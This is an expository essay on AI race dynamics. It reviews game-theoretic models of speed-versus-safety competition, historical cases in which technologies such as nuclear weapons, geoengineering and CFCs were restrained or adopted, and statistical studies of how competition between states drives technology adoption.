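The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

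A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so when *μ* is small, a reckless team can beat a much more skilled one.

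Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, or *se*/*μ* = 1/2, which gives *s* = *μ*/(2*e*) (or complete safety, if that exceeds 1).

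With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams settle at half safety, and the chance of disaster is 1/2. Each team still wins half the time, so neither gains an advantage. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4, compared with 1/2 if both had taken full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

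| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, and lowering enmity between teams always reduces it. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

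Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions until the runner-up would no longer gain by taking even fewer, so the winning AI is less safe when the runner-up is closer. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

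For a single team, this model is structural, because *n*, *μ*, *e* and the state of knowledge determine the safety level. A more scrupulous team loses more often. Actors can improve safety only by changing these conditions. Armstrong and colleagues think that technology largely determines *μ*, although funders could favour kinds of research where risk-taking gains little. Teams can reduce enmity (*e*) by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and can reduce their number (*n*) by merging.

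### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Better safety methods don't automatically make a race safer, because developers can use them to move faster. Suppose a new test cuts the risk of each step forward from 4 percent to 2 percent. A developer who then takes three steps instead of one runs a total risk of nearly 6 percent. Economists and political scientists have built several models of this trade-off between safety and performance.

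*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each split a limited budget between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm just as hard if it had dropped out, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

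This would explain how executives can warn of disaster and keep building without being hypocrites or fools. The outcome comes almost entirely from the structure of the competition, since the firms would all prefer a different race. Yet in the same model, a firm can still influence its rivals. If it can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, they should slow down as well. Making the commitment credible is the hard part, because rivals have no reason to respond to a promise that the firm can quietly drop next quarter.

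Governments have more options, but these can make AGI either safer or more dangerous. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, the extra resources may fund more safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Critics of intervention would object that this could give a few incumbents a protected market.

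*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites two studies of such races coauthored by the political scientist Robert Trager. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examine how investment in safety changes when rivals differ in capability and are unsure of each other's. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race to deploy a risky technology in which whoever waits learns more about the danger, so waiting has value even without an agreement.

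### Rivals who can respond

In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses once, but real developers see at least some of what their rivals do and can respond. Suppose the two developers in the worked example play the game without inspectors repeatedly, and each threatens to race forever once the other has raced. Racing gains a developer 1 point now (4 instead of 3) but loses it 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Developers who care enough about the future can therefore sustain mutual restraint without inspectors. If each round counts for a fraction *δ* of the round before, restraint is stable when *δ* is at least 1/3.

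The threat of renewed racing is useless if a competitor can win everything in one round. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The threat of renewed arming can keep weapons below the level of an all-out arms race, but it can't keep them close to zero if each state would gain a lot by conquering the other. With so few weapons on each side, a sudden build-up and attack might succeed, and a conquered state can't retaliate. Rival AI powers would face the same limit if a short burst of secret progress could give one of them a permanent lead.

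Fudenberg and Koh model restraint and response together. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's rises. The firms are "pacing" when both stay level with safety knowledge.

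The outcome depends on the hazard, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time in a race. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing isn't stable, because either firm would do better by racing forever. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't, because a leader gains by easing off for a while even against a rival that never slows down. Between the two cutoffs, both permanent pacing and permanent racing are stable.

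Fudenberg and Koh use *α* = 2 and *β* = 1 in their illustrations. With those values and a constant hazard of 0.3, if safety advances at half of racing speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so pacing can't last. At 80 percent of racing speed, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, so the firms could settle into either pattern. At 90 percent, they are 0.1 and 0.2, so permanent racing is no longer stable. Funding faster safety research can therefore give the firms a choice they didn't have before, even if their executives become no more cautious.

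Where both patterns are stable, the two firms can only choose between them together. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is small, but it means that a leader that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. If safety is already far behind, the leader races forever even when its rival would have slowed down, because waiting for safety to catch up costs too much.

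Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival sees a new model only after a lag *L*, a firm can race unseen during that time and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With *g* at one half, a one-year lag gives it a lead equal to six months of racing. At intermediate hazards, firms will keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. They could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside body such as METR that tracks their unreleased systems.

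This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result, where knowledge was dangerous, because the two models give players different ways to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival who breaks away, but only if they see it happen. Armstrong and colleagues' teams can't react to what they learn, so they can use knowledge only to decide when to gamble.

Even then, more transparency isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which stopping is permanent, a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and the rival may be an irrational type that never stops. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow, but it also makes it more attractive to keep racing until the rival has visibly stopped. In one numerical example, the rival has about an 8 percent chance of being rational (odds of 0.09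 to 1). When the average delay is more than about 2.3 time units, rational firms could still agree to stop together at once. When it is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, that agreement no longer holds and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Cooperation becomes possible again only when news is faster still. Partial monitoring could thus be worse than none, at least when trust is this low.

### Fixed and alterable parameters

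The table sorts each model's parameters by whether anyone could change them within a year or two. Some of the entries are judgements, since few of the models measure time in months or years.

| Model | Mostly fixed in the short run | What an actor can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Worked game | Gain from racing alone | Legislators or the developers together: detection and fines. Each developer: what its rival expects |
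| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Rivalry between the economies | Researchers: how much safety work slows capability |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Capability gap, technical uncertainty | Countries: the winner's advantage, by agreeing to share benefits |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Value of skill compared with risk | Teams: enmity, mergers, disclosure |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Value of being first | Firms: credible commitments. Governments: number of firms, resources, a cautious public project |
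| Emery-Xu, Park and Trager | Differences in capability | States: what they reveal |
| Stafford, Trager and Dafoe | How fast waiting brings knowledge | States: when to use the technology |
| Fearon | Military technology, gains from conquest | States: arms levels, within limits |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Hazard, profit from capability | Firms: disclosure lag. Funders: speed of safety research |
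| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Hazard, damage from a rival's progress | Firms and monitors: speed of detection, trust |

Few of the entries in the last column belong to one company acting alone. Most need a rival's agreement or a government.

### Invented payoffs and single-minded players

All these payoffs are assumptions. Nobody has fitted any of the models to the behaviour of AI companies, and nobody knows whether the hazard in the real race lies above or below Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs. The models can show that a conclusion follows from certain conditions, for instance that imperfect inspection can support restraint, but they can't show that the conditions hold. *Against racing to AGI* makes the same point about its own matrix, where only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter. The order is enough to establish a prisoner's dilemma, but deciding how many inspectors to hire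 would also require estimates of how large the payoffs are.

Experiments can test whether people play as the theory assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a repeated race. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. This partly supports the structural reading, since a player's position affected the choice, but it also suggests that a safe move by one player can draw a safe move from the other. Participants had no company at stake, so real developers may behave differently.

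*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave AI language models a similar game, in which a race lasted nine rounds on average. Unsafe development had a higher payoff in every round, but each unsafe choice raised the risk of losing everything at the end. The language models followed more extreme policies than people did, and varied less. If companies come to rely on such systems for strategic advice, results from human players may be a poor guide to how the companies will race.

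The models also treat each company or country as one player with one set of aims. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, models the race as a series of interactions between two main actors, the United States and China. This simplification is reasonable when a government acts as a unit, but a board can split, and engineers can refuse to work on a release they think unsafe. A two-player model leaves out subordinates such as these engineers, or Tolstoy's corporals, so it will miss any restraint that starts with them.

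## Historical cases of technologies restrained, delayed or adopted

Historical cases involve real stakes, and they include the subordinates whom the models leave out. But the lessons depend heavily on which cases people pick. Pessimists can cite the hydrogen bomb, which both superpowers had built by 1955, and optimists can cite ozone-damaging chemicals, which nearly every country has stopped making.

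### Choosing the cases

Anyone who searches for examples of restraint will find some, but to know how common restraint is, they would also need to count the equally tempting technologies that people built. Suppose someone finds 160 technologies that people gave up or put off. That would be half of all tempting technologies if there were 320, but only 1% if there were 16,000. Nobody has that total, and it isn't clear how anyone would count it.

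Cases of restraint are easy to undercount because people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, while technologies that were never built get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, makes this point in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. He adds that when a state drops a promising weapon because of its risks, later readers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

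A technology may go unused because it doesn't work, because it isn't profitable or because something else serves the same purpose, and none of these is deliberate restraint. To tell the difference, an investigator can look for estimates of the technology's value from before the decision, records of what the decision-makers told each other, and people in a similar position who went ahead. Later events also help, since a government that dropped a weapon only because of its price should return to it when the price falls.

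### Maas's untaken paths

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says still need much more analysis. His essay sorts the delays by cause. Sometimes nobody noticed an easy improvement, as with the flying shuttle, which reached weavers in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving. Mechanised sawmills came centuries late to England because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other delays came from local tastes, government policy, or infighting, which slowed India's nuclear weapons programme. An early technical choice can also draw money away from the alternatives. Maas suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have arrived decades late because early funding and attention went to symbolic AI, in which programmers write out the rules of reasoning.

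These delays are evidence against the claim that inventions promptly follow their prerequisites. They are weaker evidence on whether people can deliberately hold a technology back, because nobody chose to delay the flying shuttle.

Maas's examples of deliberate abandonment are more relevant. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust". Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. States started or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

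Several of these technologies offered little that their owners didn't already have. A country with thousands of hydrogen bombs gains hardly anything from one that could destroy a continent. Maas acknowledges that some actors apparently stopped because they thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that in other cases the cause was political instability or haggling. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". Those cases show that such concern can lead to restraint, but not how often it does.

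Poor batteries are a more obvious explanation than buyers' tastes for the decline of the electric car, which held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s. Maas attributes the decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but batteries stored so little energy for their weight that touring was impractical whatever buyers wanted. They stayed poor until lithium-ion batteries arrived late in the century. Culture may still have played some part, but electric cars owed their feminine image partly to their short range and the lack of a hand crank, so buyers' taste for petrol cars seems to have followed from the engineering.

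### Three resisted temptations

The research group AI Impacts studied fewer cases more closely. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, it looks for cases in which someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three.

In *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), Heninger puts the direct cost of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere at $1–10 billion a year, and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Before 2006, a taboo among scientists kept publications on the idea to one or two papers a year. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published a paper on it, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year.

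Outdoor geoengineering experiments met more resistance. Researchers had tried to hold two since 2010, and neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so funding agencies rarely paid for it, and environmental groups persuaded committees and governments to stop particular experiments. Large countries then declined to use a method whose risks nobody had measured. Heninger thinks the unmeasured risks explain their inaction better than the lack of an international agreement does, since large countries often pursue their interests where the law is unclear.

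He also wrote that nobody was running outdoor experiments, but Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* reports that the start-up Make Sunsets had launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022. A taboo among scientists does little to restrain an entrepreneur who needs neither their grants nor their approval. Still, a few balloons are not enough to cool the planet, and the campaigners did prevent the experiments that would have produced good data.

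**Nuclear power.** *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (Heninger, 2023) describes how France, Italy, Germany and the United States reached different outcomes with the same technology. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government adopted a large nuclear programme without a parliamentary debate, and France now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Italy, which also depended on imported fuel, voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. Germany chose to close its plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In the United States, the regulator kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and new construction nearly ceased, although the country never decided to stop building them.

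Deliberate choices greatly changed the use of nuclear power, and they did serious harm. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution, against $0.2 billion saved on waste and accident risk. But all these countries could burn coal or gas instead, and no neighbour could conquer or bankrupt them for doing so. The controls are also not permanent. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that the push for AI is now undermining nuclear regulation.

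In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which can be faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, and blames their absence on ethics boards. Boards get little credit for approving a trial that saves lives, but are blamed if they approve one that goes wrong.

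According to Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, Pfizer and Moderna began their large ordinary trials in July 2020 and had results by November, because the American government had paid for much of the work and the virus was spreading fast. Johnson & Johnson paid for a strain of the virus for a challenge trial, but its ordinary trial finished before the strain was ready. The US National Institutes of Health also had a strain made, which its leading infectious disease official, Anthony Fauci, called a "Plan C or D". Only Britain went ahead with a challenge trial, infecting its first volunteers in March 2021.

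On this account, the companies mostly gave up challenge trials they turned out not to need. Supporters of the trials can reply that the virus strains were ready too late only because nobody hurried to make them. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early trials would have saved one to eight months. Both sides may be right, since caution in the spring of 2020 probably delayed the preparations, but by the autumn there was little left to gain from the trials.

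Heninger's colleague Korzekwa (2023) draws several lessons in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. Social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. Preventing the use of a technology also slows its improvement, because builders don't get the practice that would make it cheaper and safer. He thinks the main reason for doubt is that it's often unclear who could have captured a technology's value. For example, a vaccine that arrives a month early saves many lives, but its maker may earn little more from it.

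### Guns in Japan and Europe

Political conditions differed before each of these decisions, so it is hard to tell what effect the technology itself had. *Guns and Government* (Morillo, 1995) examines Japan, where the arrival of guns has an unusually clear date. They arrived already developed in 1543, whereas in Europe they had evolved over several centuries as governments grew stronger.

According to one account of European history, gunpowder produced stronger governments. Muskets defeated armoured knights, and cannon made castles obsolete. Fortresses built to resist cannon required long sieges and large armies, and only an efficient state could pay for them. If that account is right, Japan should have developed mass infantry and stronger governments after guns arrived in 1543, probably some decades later because guns took time to spread.

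Morillo found that most of Japan's political and military changes came before muskets became important in battle in the early 1560s. A civil war that ended in 1477 had destroyed central authority, and regional lords then built compact domains with their own laws, taxes and paid soldiers. In about 1481, one lord wrote that it was better to buy a hundred cheap spears than one famous sword. Armies had often numbered in the hundreds, but by the 1540s and 1550s those of single domains had grown to a few tens of thousands. When guns arrived, the lords bought them and gave them to infantry who were already disciplined.

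After Japan was unified around 1600 under rulers who wanted stability, its rapid development of weapons almost stopped. Maas lists this as a 250-year ban on firearms, but Morillo describes no ban. In his account, the domains no longer fought one another, the country closed itself to outsiders in 1640, and nobody in power gained from better guns.

Morillo's comparison counts against the idea that guns create strong governments, but it doesn't show that people were free to choose. The lords built their states under threat of conquest, and innovation slowed when the threat ended, as Dafoe's thesis about military competition predicts. Choice seems to have mattered more afterwards, when the new rulers deliberately preserved the peace that made better weapons unnecessary. They could do so because they controlled their domestic rivals and foreign ones stayed away, until Western warships ended that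 arrangement in the 1850s.

Morillo can show that large armies in Japan didn't need guns, but with only two cases, it's harder to say what would have happened in Europe without guns.

### Five attempts at control

According to Scharre and Lamberth (2022), the success of arms control for modern weapons depends on its desirability, meaning a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people find it, and on its political and social feasibility. Their report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) cites Sean Watts, who found that states have historically resisted limits on weapons that promise dominance. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) go further and find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

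The table compares five technologies on these points. The entries are rough judgements about the period when governments were deciding what to do.

| Technology | Advantage to users | Substitutes | Capable actors | Ease of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, quick once built | None as a deterrent | One state in 1945, dozens later | Moderate: large plants, visible tests | No ban, but only nine states have them |
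| Biological weapons | Uncertain in battle | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Many states | Very hard: vaccine laboratories look similar | Ban, with a huge secret violation |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other fertility treatments | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | Moderate | Many national bans, no confirmed birth |
| Strong encryption | Large and immediate for business | Weak encryption, a poor one | Any good programmer | Nearly impossible | Export limits, then free spread |
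| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Moderate, commercial | Available within years | A few large firms, later more | Fairly easy: air samples | Near-complete phase-out |

#### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to a United Nations commission. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have used a veto to escape swift punishment for breaking the rules. The plan would have started with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until a later stage. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed first, within three months, and each country to punish its own violators. In December ten members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

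Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure to bring nuclear weapons under international control had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials thought they needed American bombs to defend Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviets. President Truman made matters worse by choosing Bernard Baruch as negotiator, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch was a financier with no expertise in atomic matters, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better negotiator would have succeeded.

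They think only a very different history could have changed the result. One of their examples is Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, which a historian has suggested might have brought more accommodating leaders to power. That is an odd example of a structural obstacle, since it concerns one man. They also warn that this is a single episode and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

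A more modest form of control succeeded later. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their weapons, the other members promised not to acquire any, and international inspectors checked those members' civilian nuclear plants. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, North Korea left it, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

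The treaty was probably only one of the reasons more states didn't build nuclear weapons. Some members never wanted a bomb, and others gave up their programmes under American pressure or in return for American protection. Deliberate choices therefore had little effect on whether the superpowers armed themselves, but more on how many other states followed and what form the controls took. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as a technology too useful to give up, which is true of the superpowers but not of the many states that gave them up.

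#### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons. Nuclear powers gave up little by signing the treaty, which had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian business and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the real cause until 1992.

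Nixon's decision ended the US biological weapons programme and brought forward the ban, so choice affected both whether restraint happened and when. The ban's form was also a choice, though a constrained one, because weapons and vaccines are made with much the same equipment. The Soviet Union, one of the ban's sponsors, ignored it for two decades, and Korzekwa cites the Soviet programme as his best example of a government secretly breaking a strong norm.

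#### Human cloning

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many governments banned the cloning of people, and nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. This is weak evidence of restraint, because there was little temptation to clone people. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, a failure rate that few parents or doctors would accept, and infertile couples had other treatments. Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that the benefits of cloning would be slow to arrive.

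The bans probably changed how cloning was controlled more than how many clones were made. Similar controls on gene editing did not stop someone who wanted to go ahead. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the twins had been born.

#### Encryption

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written by Vermeer for the research institute RAND, compares AI with several earlier technologies, including encryption. In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting officials with legal authority obtain the keys. Few people wanted to buy it, and in 1994 a researcher showed how users could bypass the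 part that gave officials access.

The export rules had some effect for a time. Software companies sold weaker versions abroad, with 40-bit keys. In 1997 a student broke such a key in three and a half hours. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a strong encryption program in 1991. Copies spread abroad, and his supporters later exported the code legally by printing it in a book. Companies complained that foreign rivals were taking their customers, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

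Export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, but they couldn't last, because once a strong encryption program was public, each further copy cost almost nothing. Many websites still supported the weak encryption that the rules had allowed after those rules ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick these sites into using it.

#### The ozone layer

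Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production, and they soon agreed to phase the chemicals out almost completely. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and replacements were feasible. Anyone could check the results by sampling the air. Scientists detected new illegal emissions this way in 2018 and traced much of them to eastern China.

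Deliberate choices made it easier to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, though this is usually called an easy case. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s when the threat of regulation faded, and resumed it in 1986 when the threat returned. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and rich members later paid poorer ones to switch. These measures changed the payoffs, much as the inspectors do in the worked game. Without them, CFCs might well have been replaced eventually, but a twenty-year delay would have done a great deal of damage.

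### Petrov and Arkhipov

In two famous cases from the Cold War, a single officer may have prevented a nuclear war.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he didn't trust the system. It had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust.

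Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, and he had no power to launch missiles, though popular accounts sometimes say he refused to fire. Had he reported an attack, his superiors could still have waited for ground radar to confirm it. The Russian government later insisted that neither country would have launched on the evidence of one system. That claim is self-serving, and nobody can be sure what the leaders would have done at such a tense time with only a few minutes to decide. Petrov thought that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. If he was right, who was on duty that night affected at least what the leaders heard.

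Vasily Arkhipov's story has weaker sources. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were dropping small charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual version, three officers had to agree before firing it, two wanted to, and Arkhipov refused.

The story that Vasili Arkhipov cast the deciding vote against firing a Soviet submarine's nuclear torpedo in 1962 comes mainly from recollections that appeared decades later. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Orlov said that Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface, but he did not describe a two-to-one vote. Arkhipov's own account places the danger after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired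 near it and Savitsky thought that war had begun. Another submarine captain doubted that Savitsky had meant to use the torpedo. Arkhipov probably helped to calm a dangerous situation, but it isn't clear that he cast a deciding vote.

Neither man changed whether nuclear weapons existed or how governments controlled them, but Petrov's case is an example of human oversight of an automated system. He could question the satellite warning only because the system's designers had put a person between it and the response, and because he had reason to distrust what he saw.

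### How far the cases apply to AI

On most points in the table, AI resembles the technologies that were hardest to control. Like nuclear weapons, it could give its users a large and fairly quick advantage, and for many uses it has no good substitute. Like encryption, it is a commercial product, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the parameters. But few organisations have the money and computing power to train the most advanced systems, so in the number of capable actors AI is closer to early nuclear technology.

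Maas names several features that helped restrain past technologies but are weak or absent in AI: a long development path with no profits along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. The geoengineering taboo is a poor model for AI because, as Korzekwa points out, it worked on a small young field, whereas many people have already built careers in AI. He also notes that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine.

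The nuclear comparison fails in other ways. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies lead in AI. A country that can reliably strike back gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Nuclear negotiations also began after the world had seen what a bomb did to Hiroshima. Some differences favour cooperation today. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers' interests were less opposed than in 1946 and that the powers knew more about each other.

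Proposals such as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrow inspections and limits on who may have the technology from the form of nuclear control that lasted. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that non-proliferation has the strongest precedent among international options, but warn that it may work less well for AI. Korzekwa notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, a treaty that limited such systems to nine countries, as with nuclear weapons, would not be enough.

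## Statistical studies of leaders, inventors and the international system

Stanislav Petrov's story can't show how often one person's judgement changes what happens. Similarly, if an economy recovers after a new president takes office, the recovery might have happened anyway. With fifty changes of president, an investigator can work out how much growth usually varies by chance and check whether it varies more when the president changes.

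Large samples also limit what a study can measure. The investigator needs the same measurement for every country and year, so most studies use things that governments count, such as kilometres of railway or national income. Nobody has counted oversight in this way, and none of the best-known studies of leaders, inventors and competing states measured it.

### Competition between states and the spread of technology

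If Dafoe is right that competition forces societies to adopt new technologies, they should adopt them faster when competition is fiercer. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured adoption by the yearly growth in the amount of each technology per person. They stopped counting a technology once its heaviest user began to give it up, so a country that sent fewer telegrams after getting telephones didn't appear to be falling behind.

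Most countries get most of their technology from abroad. This technology usually threatens somebody at home, who asks the government to keep it out. The government may agree, but it has more reason to refuse when it fears other states. Milner and Solstad expect this fear to be more common when power is spread among many states than when a few states hold most of it.

To measure how concentrated power was, they took each state's average share of the world total for six resources: population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If *s* is a state's share and *n* is the number of states, then

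concentration = √[(sum of all *s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

This measure is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has 100 percent. For four states, it is 0.2 if their shares are 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, and 0.6 if their shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. The actual figure ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

Countries adopted technology faster when concentration was low. According to the estimates, a typical fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, raises the growth in a technology's use from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. At the higher rate, use doubles about four years sooner. Comparable changes in democracy, civil war or war between states had smaller effects.

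Technology also makes states powerful, so adoption might be changing the concentration of power. Milner and Solstad checked this with a Granger test, which shows whether adding the past values of one series improves a forecast of another series based on its own past. Past concentration helped forecast adoption, but past adoption didn't help forecast concentration. This is evidence against simple reverse causation, although a third factor could still have changed concentration first and adoption later.

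The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but that number overstates the strength of the evidence. Concentration has only one value a year for the whole world and changes slowly, so the result depends on a few long swings during which many other things also changed. When Milner and Solstad reduced the data to 188 yearly averages, concentration alone accounted for 40 percent of the variation in adoption. Adding the world's average level of democracy cut concentration's estimated effect by about a third. The link between concentration and adoption held in many other checks. It also became about 20 percent stronger when they excluded televisions and cash machines, as one would expect if governments were acting from fear, since these technologies are of little use against a foreign enemy.

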